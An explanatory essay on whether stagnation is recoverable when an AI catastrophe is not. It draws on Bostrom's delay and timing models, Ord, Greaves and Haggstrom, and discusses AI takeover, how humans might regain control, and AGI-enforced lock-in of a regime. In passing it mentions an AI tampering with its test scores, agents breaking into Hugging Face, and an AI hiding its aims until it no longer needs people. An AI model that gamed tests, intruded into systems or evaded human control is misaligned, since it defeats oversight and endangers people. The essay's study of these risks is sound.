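# Can stagnation be recovered from when an AI catastrophe cannot?

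## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Economic stagnation is a long period in which technology and income per person grow very slowly or not at all. Some investors, economists and philosophers argue that slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is reckless, because a civilization without growth is in grave danger and AI is the most likely source of growth. Others answer that humanity can recover from a century of slow growth but might never recover from an AI system that escapes human control, or from a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow.

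### The argument for speed, and the reply

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, argues that stagnation threatens social order. In a New York Times interview of June 2025, excerpted in the blog post *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), he said that society "unravels" if it finds no way back to progress, because its institutions presuppose growth. He called AI "the only thing we have". Six months later, in The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he said of AI that, with no other source of growth, "we would be out of our minds not to take it." Yet Thiel expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s, and he doubts that this is enough to end the stagnation.

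A different version starts from physical danger. In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Aschenbrenner writes that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He argues that people spend more on protecting themselves as they grow richer, so halting growth would leave humanity stuck at a level of technology that can already destroy it. He was writing about growth in general, and he lists rogue AI among the dangers. His argument therefore supports faster AI only if AI increases safety through growth by more than it directly reduces it.

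The reply to all this has four steps:

1. Stagnation can end later. People who want growth back can take up the work that their predecessors dropped.
2. Nobody can undo an AI catastrophe.
3. An irreversible loss deserves more weight than a reversible loss of the same size.
4. So humanity should accept slower progress in order to reduce the risk from AI.

As it stands, the conclusion doesn't specify how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, favours acceleration but says he would accept a year of delay if it lowered the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a decade of delay for a reduction of one point. Many people who call for caution might make the same two choices. Barnett mainly disputes that a delay would reduce the risk by anything like ten points.

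The phrase "of the same size" also needs care. A permanent loss is usually bigger than a temporary one because it lasts longer. If the size of a loss already includes its duration, giving irreversible losses extra weight counts duration twice, unless there is another reason for the extra weight. The usual reason given is option value, explained below.

### The vocabulary

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be the clearest example. *Permanent stagnation* is stagnation from which civilization never recovers, so that it never reaches its potential. For example, people might live much as they do today for a hundred thousand years, until an asteroid kills them all.

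*Misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A program is misaligned in a small way if it tampers with its test scores when its developers wanted it to solve the test. *Lock-in* is a state in which one set of values, rulers or institutions persists indefinitely and nobody can displace it. One example is a world government whose automated police detect every conspiracy in time to stop it. An *AI catastrophe* is an existential catastrophe that results from misaligned AI or from lock-in that AI makes possible. An AI failure that blacked out a continent for a month would not qualify, because the survivors could rebuild.

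The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the *cumulative risk*, which determines the chance of surviving that period. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk over a century is 0.1, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. Over a thousand years at the same rate, the cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is about 37%.

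*State risk* comes from remaining at a given level of technology, so it grows with the time spent there. For example, every year that nuclear missiles stay on alert is another year in which a false alarm could start a war. *Transition risk* comes from the step of introducing a new technology, such as switching on the first AI system able to outwit its operators. Waiting adds to state risk, and it lowers transition risk only if people use the time to make the step safer.

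The *time of perils* is the hypothesis that the hazard rate is high now and will be much lower if humanity gets through this period. Aschenbrenner argues that humanity is advanced enough to build the means of its own destruction but not yet advanced enough to care sufficiently about safety. If he is right, a long stagnation would prolong the period of high risk.

How bad a delay is also depends on whose interests count. A *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who exist now, while an *impersonal view* also counts those of all possible future people. If a cure for ageing were delayed by forty years, today's seventy-year-olds would lose nearly everything it could have given them, which is a very large loss on a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, those forty years may be a tiny part of a future that lasts millions of years. Barnett gives most weight to people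 alive today because, he argues, nobody can predict what a policy will do over such long periods. He does not say that later people matter less.

### A pause, a stagnation and a permanent stagnation

A pause in frontier AI stops work on the most capable systems and leaves the rest of the economy alone. Suppose governments imposed a ten-year ban on training models larger than today's. Drug companies would still run trials, engineers would still build reactors, and firms would keep finding uses for existing models. Income per person could keep rising. Anyone who calls this stagnation assumes that growth has no source other than frontier AI, which is Thiel's premise and an empirical claim about the whole economy.

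General stagnation that later ends is a greater loss. If income per person stays flat from 2030 to 2230 and then starts to climb again, about eight generations live poorer and sicker lives than they might have. But the people of 2230 still face roughly the same choices as people did in 2030, provided that humanity has survived and can still act on them.

Thiel describes 1750 to 1970 as a time of accelerating change and says the pace has dropped since then, but not to zero. By the definition above, much of what he calls stagnation is only a slowdown.

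To argue that a pause in AI would cause permanent stagnation, one must show both that the pause would halt growth in general and that growth would never resume. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. Even convincing evidence that a country's pensions fail without growth is not evidence that stagnation would last until the year 3000.

### What the definitions leave open

Advocates of speed can point out, correctly, that the literature on existential risk has long treated stagnation as a possible existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts such catastrophes by their relation to technological maturity, his term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that any civilization could achieve. He has four classes:

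- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. It may collapse and fail to recover, level off on a plateau, or go through collapse and recovery without end.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin those prospects for good.

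AI catastrophes can fall into different classes. A dictatorship that used AI to freeze technology would count as permanent stagnation, while one that kept inventing would be a flawed realization. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so if an AI system killed every human and built its own civilization, that would not count as extinction in his sense. The outcome would be a flawed realization if that civilization had little worth, but Barnett argues that it might have a great deal.

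Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He sorts the cases by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world whose civilization survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". A comfortable plateau that never ended would meet Ord's definition, because most of what humanity could have become would be lost. But it fits none of his three cases well, because civilization would survive and life would not be terrible.

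All these definitions require permanence. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* had already separated "endurable" risks, where people recover from the damage or find ways to cope, from "terminal" ones, where the victims are annihilated or permanently crippled. The reference entry *Existential catastrophe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, also counts a collapse of civilization only if it is both global and irreversible. Permanent stagnation is therefore unrecoverable by definition, and the open question is how likely a given stagnation is to become permanent.

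People could not tell just by looking that they were living through an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that AI has made impossible to remove, a fact known only to its inner circle. Everyone else rationally goes on hoping for a liberation that will never come. If "existential catastrophe" covers only events that actually destroy most of the value of the future, people can never be certain in advance which events those are. People three centuries into a stagnation would face the same uncertainty, since they might or might not be one discovery away from renewed growth.

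Greaves inclines towards defining an existential catastrophe as an event that removes more than some large fraction of the expected value (value weighted by probability) of humanity's future. She suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. If permanent stagnation would destroy nearly all the value of the future and temporary stagnation nearly none, then a stagnation with probability *p* of becoming permanent removes roughly a fraction *p* of the expected value. At *p* = 10%, it is not an existential catastrophe under either threshold, though the expected loss is about as large as that from a 10% chance of extinction. Both the classification and the expected loss depend on *p*, which has to be estimated separately whichever definition is used.

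### From "not now" to "never"

The 2025 EA Forum essay *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* claims that failing to build advanced AI would be a loss on a similar scale to extinction. It is written for longtermists, who believe that future people matter morally, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that people today can affect how their lives go.

The essay compares two outcomes. In one, misaligned AI destroys humanity this century and the value of the future is zero. In the other, people fear AI too much to build it. They live on Earth for perhaps another 100,000 years, about as well as people do now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills them, and they realise about a billionth of what was possible. Both outcomes lose practically everything compared with a future that realises half of its potential. The comparison is sound if the figures are right,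 and anyone who cares about humanity's long-run potential should accept its general conclusion even if they doubt the exact figures.

On policy, the essay warns that a moratorium on AI research is itself risky because it makes the stagnation outcome more likely. But in that outcome, nobody *ever* builds advanced AI. For a pause that begins in the 2020s to last even a hundred thousand years, some 4,000 generations would each have to keep refusing to build it, or some event would have to take the ability away from all later generations. The essay offers no mechanism for either.

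By the essay's own values, an AI catastrophe and a future in which nobody ever builds advanced AI are about equally bad. Suppose a pause lowers the chance of the first by *r* and raises the chance of the second by *q*. Leaving aside the harm from the delay itself, the pause is worthwhile whenever *r* is larger than *q*. For example, a pause that cut the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points and had a one percent chance of becoming a permanent ban would be worthwhile.

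A defender of the essay could try to supply the missing mechanism. Enforcing a worldwide ban might take so much surveillance that the enforcers could never be removed, which would also be lock-in. A shrinking population might run out of researchers, or a war might destroy the industries that make computer chips. Evidence can count for or against each of these claims.

### Option value

Option value is the extra value an action has because it keeps later choices open, when people expect to learn something before they have to choose. It is the best reason to give irreversible losses special weight, and a small two-period example shows how it arises.

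In this example, a good future with AI has a value of 100, and an AI catastrophe and permanent stagnation each have a value of 0. In the first period, developers have a design that has an 80% chance of being safe, but they cannot tell whether it is. If they build it immediately, the expected value is 80.

If they wait, they find out. Should the design prove safe, they build it in the second period for a value of 99, since the delay costs 1. Should it prove unsafe, they shelve it and have an even chance of finding a safe design instead, also worth 99. Waiting is then worth

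0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 99 = 89.1.

Waiting yields a gain of 9.1 over building at once because developers can still build later, but they cannot reverse the decision once they have built an unsafe system.

That gain disappears if waiting removes a choice. Let *d* be the probability that, during the first period, society permanently loses the ability to build advanced AI or suffers some other existential catastrophe. Waiting is now worth (1 − *d*) × 89.1, which falls below 80 once *d* passes about 10%. The numbers are invented, but in general waiting preserves both choices only if nothing removes one in the meantime.

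Waiting is also useless if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Developers would then take the same gamble one period later, for 0.8 × 99 = 79.2, which is slightly worse than starting at once. Barnett believes that a real delay would be close to this case. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them at scale and fixed what went wrong, and that a halt to AI would mostly interrupt that process. He adds that language models have become better at following their users' wishes over several years of development. His examples support learning by use when people survive a failure and can study it, but they are weaker evidence about a technology whose first serious failure might leave nobody able to fix it.

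### The questions to answer

Testing the reply means answering these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What does humanity lose if progress stops for a while and then resumes, and how does the answer change between the impersonal and the person-affecting view?
2. Is an AI catastrophe really beyond undoing, both when misaligned AI takes control and when a human regime uses AI to entrench itself?
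3. Could a shrinking population end growth for good, with no disaster at all?
4. If a civilization did stagnate or collapse, how likely is it that growth would start again?
5. How much danger from other sources builds up while humanity waits, and does waiting make the step to advanced AI any safer?
6. Given all those quantities, how long a delay is worth the risk that it removes?

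## What is lost when progress is delayed but later resumes

Suppose technological progress stops for a hundred years, nothing else goes wrong, and progress then resumes at its old pace. On an impersonal view, even a very small reduction in existential risk would justify the delay. On a person-affecting view, the delay would be close to a total loss, because nearly everyone alive at the start would die before progress resumed.

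### The cost to the whole future

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives never happen because of a delay. He imagined humanity spread across the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed it has about 10^13 (ten trillion) stars, with an average of ten billion people around each, so it would hold 10^23 people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay would prevent 10^23 lives, or more than ten trillion per second.

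A far higher estimate assumes that human minds could run on computers. Bostrom put the computing power available from one star at 10^42 operations per second, and the needs of one human brain at 10^17 or less. At those rates the supercluster could run 10^38 minds, and each second of delay would lose about 10^29 lives. Nobody can yet build the technology that either estimate assumes, but Bostrom's argument requires only that the number be huge.

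Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay loses only the years of the delay, while an existential catastrophe loses all the years that would have followed. If the future lasts *T* years and each year is worth about the same, a delay of *d* years loses a fraction *d*/*T* of the total. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains about 1% of the total, which equals the loss from a delay of about *T*/100 years. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom considered a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk to be worth more than ten million years of delay.

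By the same reasoning, a hundred-year delay to a billion-year future costs

100 / 1,000,000,000 = one part in ten million.

A century's pause would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than 0.00001 percentage points. The number of lives per second doesn't affect this threshold, because it multiplies the losses from delay and catastrophe equally. Someone who expects trillions of future people and someone who expects 10^38 should accept the same trade if they agree on how long the future will last.

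The loss from a century-long pause depends on how long the future lasts. The pause takes up 0.01% of a million-year future but 1% of a 10,000-year one. In the shorter future, it would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point to make up for the delay.

Such a large ratio can also count against a pause. If a century without progress raised the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in ten million, the expected loss from the delay would double. On the impersonal view, then, the length of a temporary delay hardly matters in itself, and the decision depends on whether the delay makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely.

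All this assumes that a good life in a million years matters as much as a good life today. Economists often give less weight to welfare the later it comes. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a century's delay would remove 63% of the value of everything that follows it, and Bostrom's exchange rate would no longer hold. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord rejects such discounting, as most moral philosophers do. He points to experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when others, such as future generations, received a benefit, even if they might want their own early. He accepts that humanity may not survive to enjoy later benefits, but treats that as a risk to estimate directly.

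In 2003, Bostrom used the phrase "astronomical waste" for what is lost if humanity expands into space late. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers usually mean the loss if humanity never expands, for example because an asteroid kills everyone first. People who quote the phrase to argue for faster progress are closer to Bostrom's usage, but they leave out his conclusion.

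### When the end of the future moves too

The figure of one in ten million is based on the assumption that humanity's future ends on a fixed date, so that a late start means fewer good years. Ord's chapter shows how much depends on this assumption. He plots humanity's value per year as a curve over time, and the area under it is the total value of the future. Bringing all progress forward by a year shifts the curve left, and delaying it shifts it right.

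Write *v*(now) for the value of a year at today's level and *v*(end) for the value of humanity's last year. With a fixed end date, a delay of *d* years adds *d* years at today's level and removes *d* years at the final level. The loss is about

(*v*(end) − *v*(now)) × *d*.

If a delay of *d* years in progress also postpones humanity's end by *d* years, humanity still lives through its whole original future, plus *d* extra years at today's level. It gains about *v*(now) × *d*, as long as life today is worth living.

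For example, suppose a year at today's level is worth 1 and a year at the final level is worth 1,000. If the end date is fixed, a century's delay replaces 100 years at the final level with 100 years at today's level, a loss of 99,900. If the end date moves back by a century too, the delay only adds 100 years at today's level, a gain of 100. A billion-year future spent almost entirely at the final level is worth about 10^12 in total, so the loss of 99,900 is again one part in ten million. Bostrom's ratio is the special case of Ord's formula in which the end date is fixed and the future is far better than the present for most of its length.

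Neither formula contains the length of the future. As Ord points out, the value of an advance or a delay is the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, unless a longer future also reaches a higher level of value per year. The loss from extinction, by contrast, grows in proportion to the length of the future.

In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) turns this into an objection to the usual case for speed. He distinguishes ends whose date faster progress would not change, such as the sun burning out or an unstoppable asteroid hitting Earth, from ends that humanity causes and would reach sooner, such as by discovering a technology that inevitably kills everyone. In the version of the essay on the website of the research organisation Forethought, Ord compares faster progress in the second case to skipping a good early track on an album. The listener reaches the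 best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. Because nobody knows which kind of end awaits humanity, he thinks the case for advancing progress across the board is weak. He would rather advance some kinds of progress relative to others.

The same ignorance weakens the impersonal case against delay. If advanced AI were certain to kill everyone within a year of its invention, inventing it a century later would give humanity another century. Ord allows that faster progress can still be valuable, even when it makes humanity end sooner, if it lets humanity skip some of the danger it would have faced in the intervening years.

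Ord also distinguishes a delay from a permanent change of pace. Suppose growth resumes after a stagnation but is permanently 1% slower. If the value of each year would have risen in a straight line from near zero until a fixed end, the slowdown loses 1% of the future's entire value, as much as one percentage point of extinction risk. If humanity would instead have reached a ceiling after 10,000 years, the slowdown delays reaching it by about a century, and the loss is again tiny. Ord suspects that many apparent changes of pace are really shifts in timing, because somebody would have made the breakthrough eventually. He notes that farming began independently in at least five parts of the world.

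### The cost to people alive today

Under person-affecting views, almost none of these future lives count. Bostrom explained in 2003 that any policy large enough to affect the distant future also changes which couples meet and when they conceive, and therefore who is born. The people born after a century's delay would be different individuals from those born without it, and neither group would be worse off than it would otherwise have been. That leaves only the delay's effect on people who already exist.

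If people now alive would otherwise die at the usual age, each would lose about 40 years of life on average through extinction. Bostrom ranked a loss of that size alongside poverty and disease, as very important but without automatic priority over everything else. He also thought some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from very advanced technology, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. That chance gives anyone who holds a person-affecting view a strong reason to want progress soon, so they must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

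In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, to bring cures for disease and for ageing itself. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, some 620 million would die during a ten-year delay, and resuming progress in the eleventh year would not help them. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

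His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person about 40 more years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live for about another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives the higher life expectancy when

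(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds as long as *x* is below about 97%.

At exactly 97%, launching yields an average of 42 years, but people would face a 97% chance of immediate death and a 3% chance of living for many centuries. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. In later versions of the model, he gives extra years diminishing value by raising the total to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Applied to the simple comparison, this lowers the threshold only to about 93%. A discount rate of 3% a year lowers it to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much.

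The result also depends on the assumed life extension. If a successful launch raised remaining life from 40 years to 60, the same comparison would give 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Someone who doubts that any medicine could stop ageing has no reason to accept the 97% figure.

Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The test would then approve a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people, as long as the other 3% lived for 1,400 years. The average is the same as when everyone faces a 97% risk of death, but many people who would accept that risk would refuse to sacrifice almost everyone for a few survivors.

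### How long people alive today should wait

Most people who want a pause would like to see superintelligence later and safer, and the choice between now and never leaves that option out. Bostrom's timing model puts it in. People face a chance of death *m*₀ each year before the launch and *m*₁ each year after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls at a constant rate *r* as safety research advances. If the launch happens after *t* years, the expected remaining life of someone alive today is

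*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) × 1/*m*₁.

The part before the plus sign is the number of years that the person can expect to live before the launch. The rest multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the expected length of life afterwards. The launch date that makes *E*(*t*) as large as possible is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

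or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

If *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400, and AI risk falls by 10% a year (*r* = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105), the best delay is zero at an initial risk of 5%. It rises to about eight months at 20% and about nine years at 50%.

Waiting a year gives each person roughly a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch and removes about a tenth of the AI risk. If the AI risk is 5%, waiting removes only half a percentage point, which isn't worth a 2.5% chance of death. If the risk is 50%, waiting removes about five points and is worthwhile. In this model, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 18.6%, so if the initial risk is higher, the best policy is to wait until it falls to that level and then launch.

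That level depends heavily on how fast safety improves. With the same death rates, the formula gives these waits:

| Initial AI risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| Risk level at which waiting stops paying | 69% | 18.6% | 3.4% |

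Waits are short when safety improves quickly, because the work is soon done, but waiting is also pointless when safety improves slowly, unless the initial risk is very high. If safety never improved, the threshold in the bottom row would be 97%, the same as in the choice between now and never. Anyone using the model to argue about a real pause therefore needs an estimate of how fast the risk would fall during it. Bostrom varies that rate but doesn't claim to know it, and in some of his more detailed versions the risk falls fastest just after a working system exists.

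Discounting affects timing less than in the simple model. If risk falls 10% a year from an initial 20%, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. At an initial risk of 50%, it lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 11.

In the timing model, assuming a lifespan of a million years instead of 1,400 would not justify launching at almost any risk. Even an unlimited lifespan raises the level of risk at which waiting is no longer worthwhile only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because people with much to gain from a successful launch also have a strong reason to improve their odds. Lowering the benefit has a larger effect. If a successful launch raised remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the best wait would be about 11 years at an initial risk of 20% and nearly 20 years at 50%.

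A harder objection is that people might live longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate to 1 in 80 a year, the best wait at an initial risk of 20% would grow from eight months to more than six years. Bostrom accepts the point. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence might then expose them to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now.

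He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could overturn his recommendation of short delays. He argues that if death rates changed suddenly around the arrival of advanced AI, they would be more likely to rise than fall. New treatments need long trials before they reach most people, while new weapons or a major war could kill people quickly. Even so, readers who expect medical progress to continue at a good pace would have reason to favor a longer delay than the table suggests.

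People's interests also conflict in ways the average doesn't show. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with about ten years left to live would want to launch after four months, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain. If policy gives extra weight to the worst-off, he argues, the best launch date is earlier. The view that a person has had a full life by about seventy would favor a later date, but he rejects it for a world in which people could stay young.

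### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom attacks Bostrom's paper for considering only people alive today. Haggstrom, a mathematician who credits Bostrom with shaping his views on AI, was shocked to see him argue for haste. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis to future work and says that his findings alone do not support any policy. Haggstrom calls the passage on future work a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions others draw from his numbers.

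This charge has some merit. The paper's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate comparison without repeating that this holds only if one ignores future generations, and it offers the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a practical upshot. A policymaker could easily remember the slogan without the assumption. But Bostrom set out the person-affecting case for speed in 2003, in the same paper that gave the impersonal case for safety, so the 2026 argument develops an old one.

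Haggstrom's more fundamental objection is that Bostrom's calculation leaves out concern for people who don't exist yet, which Haggstrom says he has. Bostrom considers only people's concern for others who are alive now. He expects its effects roughly to cancel out, because old people care about their grandchildren, who have time to wait, and young people care about their grandparents, who don't. Haggstrom predicts that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of death in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but the health-economics estimates that Bostrom uses don't measure how much people care about humanity's survival either.

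Adding such concern to the timing model can lengthen the best wait by years. If each person values humanity's survival of the launch as much as 1,400 more years of their own life, and risk falls 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to about seven years at an initial risk of 20%, and from nine years to about 17 at 50%.

Suppose instead that future people count as much as present people, that the future would last a billion years, and that nothing else threatens humanity while it waits. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date is about 160 years away, when the risk is roughly one in a hundred million. Nobody can count on safety improving at that rate for so long, or on a century and a half without other dangers. But with the same initial risk and rate of safety progress, the best wait on the person-affecting view was eight months.

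Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient with heart disease decides for herself whether to have the operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would decide for everyone. He concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and proposes a solid majority of the world's population as the minimum. This objection would stand even if Bostrom's estimates of people's interests were right.

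In reply to critics of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible and more complex view, and is therefore worth working out separately. The paper also lists many ways a real pause could backfire, including a temporary moratorium becoming a permanent ban.

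## Whether an AI catastrophe could be undone

An AI catastrophe is irreversible by definition, and so is permanent stagnation. A fair comparison therefore has to consider how likely humanity is to recover after AI has taken control and how likely it is to recover after growth has stopped.

The expected permanent loss from an AI disaster is

(chance that it happens) × (chance that humanity never recovers) × (value lost for good).

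The claim that nobody can undo an AI catastrophe concerns only the chance that a catastrophe would be permanent if it happened. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 2%, and gives humanity a 50% chance of recovering from one, gets a 1% chance of permanent loss. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 1% and expects no recovery gets the same result. They might still disagree about what to do, since only the first has a reason to spend money on ways of regaining control.

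### Arguments that a takeover is unlikely

Some researchers doubt that AI will ever take over. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compares the standard argument for that danger with the evidence from 2023 to 2025. The argument is that AI systems will improve themselves at a growing pace, become far more capable than people, and destroy humanity in pursuit of the wrong goals. El Louadi finds no instance of any of these steps, and reports that human researchers supplied every major design advance, performance rose smoothly with computing power, and attempts at self-improvement levelled off after a cycle or two.

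This survey is now partly out of date, notably because OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 (discussed below). Even if nothing had changed since 2025, El Louadi's evidence would show only that a takeover is improbable, not whether people could reverse one.

The same is true of most of the hopeful scenarios that philosophers have studied. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

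- Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- Very powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Only the last of the four involves stopping a hostile system that already exists, and people would still have to disable it before it gained control. None of them involves humanity losing control and then regaining it.

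El Louadi does treat one danger, the concentration of power, as both well documented and hard to remedy. He cites an estimate that four firms control 90% of computing power. A reader could accept his doubts about rogue AI and still worry that a few people might use AI to rule everyone else.

### Extinction

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to recover. Another civilization might eventually take humanity's place, however. The philosopher William MacAskill estimates the odds in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilization during the hundreds of millions of years that Earth remains habitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about 50%. Taking both figures as 50%, this region stays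 empty with a probability of

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

If such civilizations would be as good as a human one on average, human extinction would destroy only a quarter as much value as people usually suppose.

These odds apply better to a plague than to an AI takeover. MacAskill expects an AI that killed humanity to continue building its own civilization, and it would then control the planet on which another species would have to evolve. Another species would have a chance only if the AI also failed, for example if it released a lethal virus and then broke down because nobody maintained its hardware. On a person-affecting view, whether another civilization follows makes no difference, because everyone alive today would be dead either way.

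### Takeover with human survivors

AI could also take control without killing everyone. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish three such outcomes. In near-extinction, the human population falls drastically and stays low for thousands of years. In a loss of autonomy, AI dominates so thoroughly that people can no longer make meaningful choices. In a loss of control, AI holds political power but may leave people considerable freedom in their private lives.

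Cappelen and colleagues do not count a mere loss of control as an existential risk. It would be the mildest of the three to live through, but people living comfortably under AI rule could be just as unable to end it as people living miserably, and comfort might make them less inclined to try.

Humanity could regain control if the AI gave it up, broke down or lost a fight. The first is hard to count on, because an AI that valued human self-government would have had little reason to seize power. A breakdown is more plausible while the AI still needs people to make chips, run power stations and repair machines. During that time, people could also cut off its supplies, much as general strikes have brought down governments, but a strike would have no effect on the AI once robots did all that work.

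How long people keep this leverage depends on what kind of AI takes over. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI systems no smarter than people could be dangerous if millions of them controlled much of the economy and many of the weapons. Such systems would make mistakes that people could exploit, so people would probably have the best chance of recovering from this kind of takeover. An AI that far exceeded human abilities would presumably avoid open conflict until it no longer needed anyone's help.

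A future run by AI might also have some value. MacAskill notes that anyone who considers an AI takeover bad for the long run must think that the AI's civilization would be worse than a human one, not just that some civilization is better than none. He suspects that most readers do think it would be worse, but they could be wrong about how much.

If the AI's civilization achieved 60% of the value that humanity would have achieved, the takeover would destroy 40% of the future's value. That loss would be below the lower of Greaves's two thresholds for an existential catastrophe and smaller than most people fear, but humans still could not reverse it.

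### How AI could keep a regime in power

No human ruler has yet made a regime permanent. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how a ruler might do so with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. MacAskill retells their argument for a government that already dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution forever:

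1. The government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned, in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
3. It gives the AGI the power to enforce the constitution. The AGI might run the country itself. Or the government might build every military and police system to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building systems that don't.
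4. As these systems learn and change, the government reloads the original AGI to check that they still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Exact copying makes a large difference because errors need not accumulate. Suppose each bit of a stored file has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. Every year, machines compare seven copies and reset each bit to the majority value. A bit stays wrong only if at least four of its copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 35 × 10^(−24). A file of a trillion bits would then have about a 3% chance of containing any errors after a billion years. Human traditions lack this protection because each generation learns by imitating the last imperfectly.

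With these steps in place, the usual causes of a regime's fall might no longer operate:

| What ended or changed past regimes | Example | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Stalin died in 1953, and Khrushchev denounced him three years later | An AGI with the ruler's aims does not age |
| A successor has other aims | Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him, and the new king helped to make Spain a democracy | The original AGI checks every later system |
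| Soldiers change sides | The Romanian army joined the revolt against Ceaușescu in 1989 | AI soldiers do not defect if their training has worked |
| A foreign power invades | Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979 | No rival exists, or none can break through the regime's defences |

MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him very closely. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of Stalin. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. Those makers could design a population that would never want to rebel, so a later dictator might not even need police.

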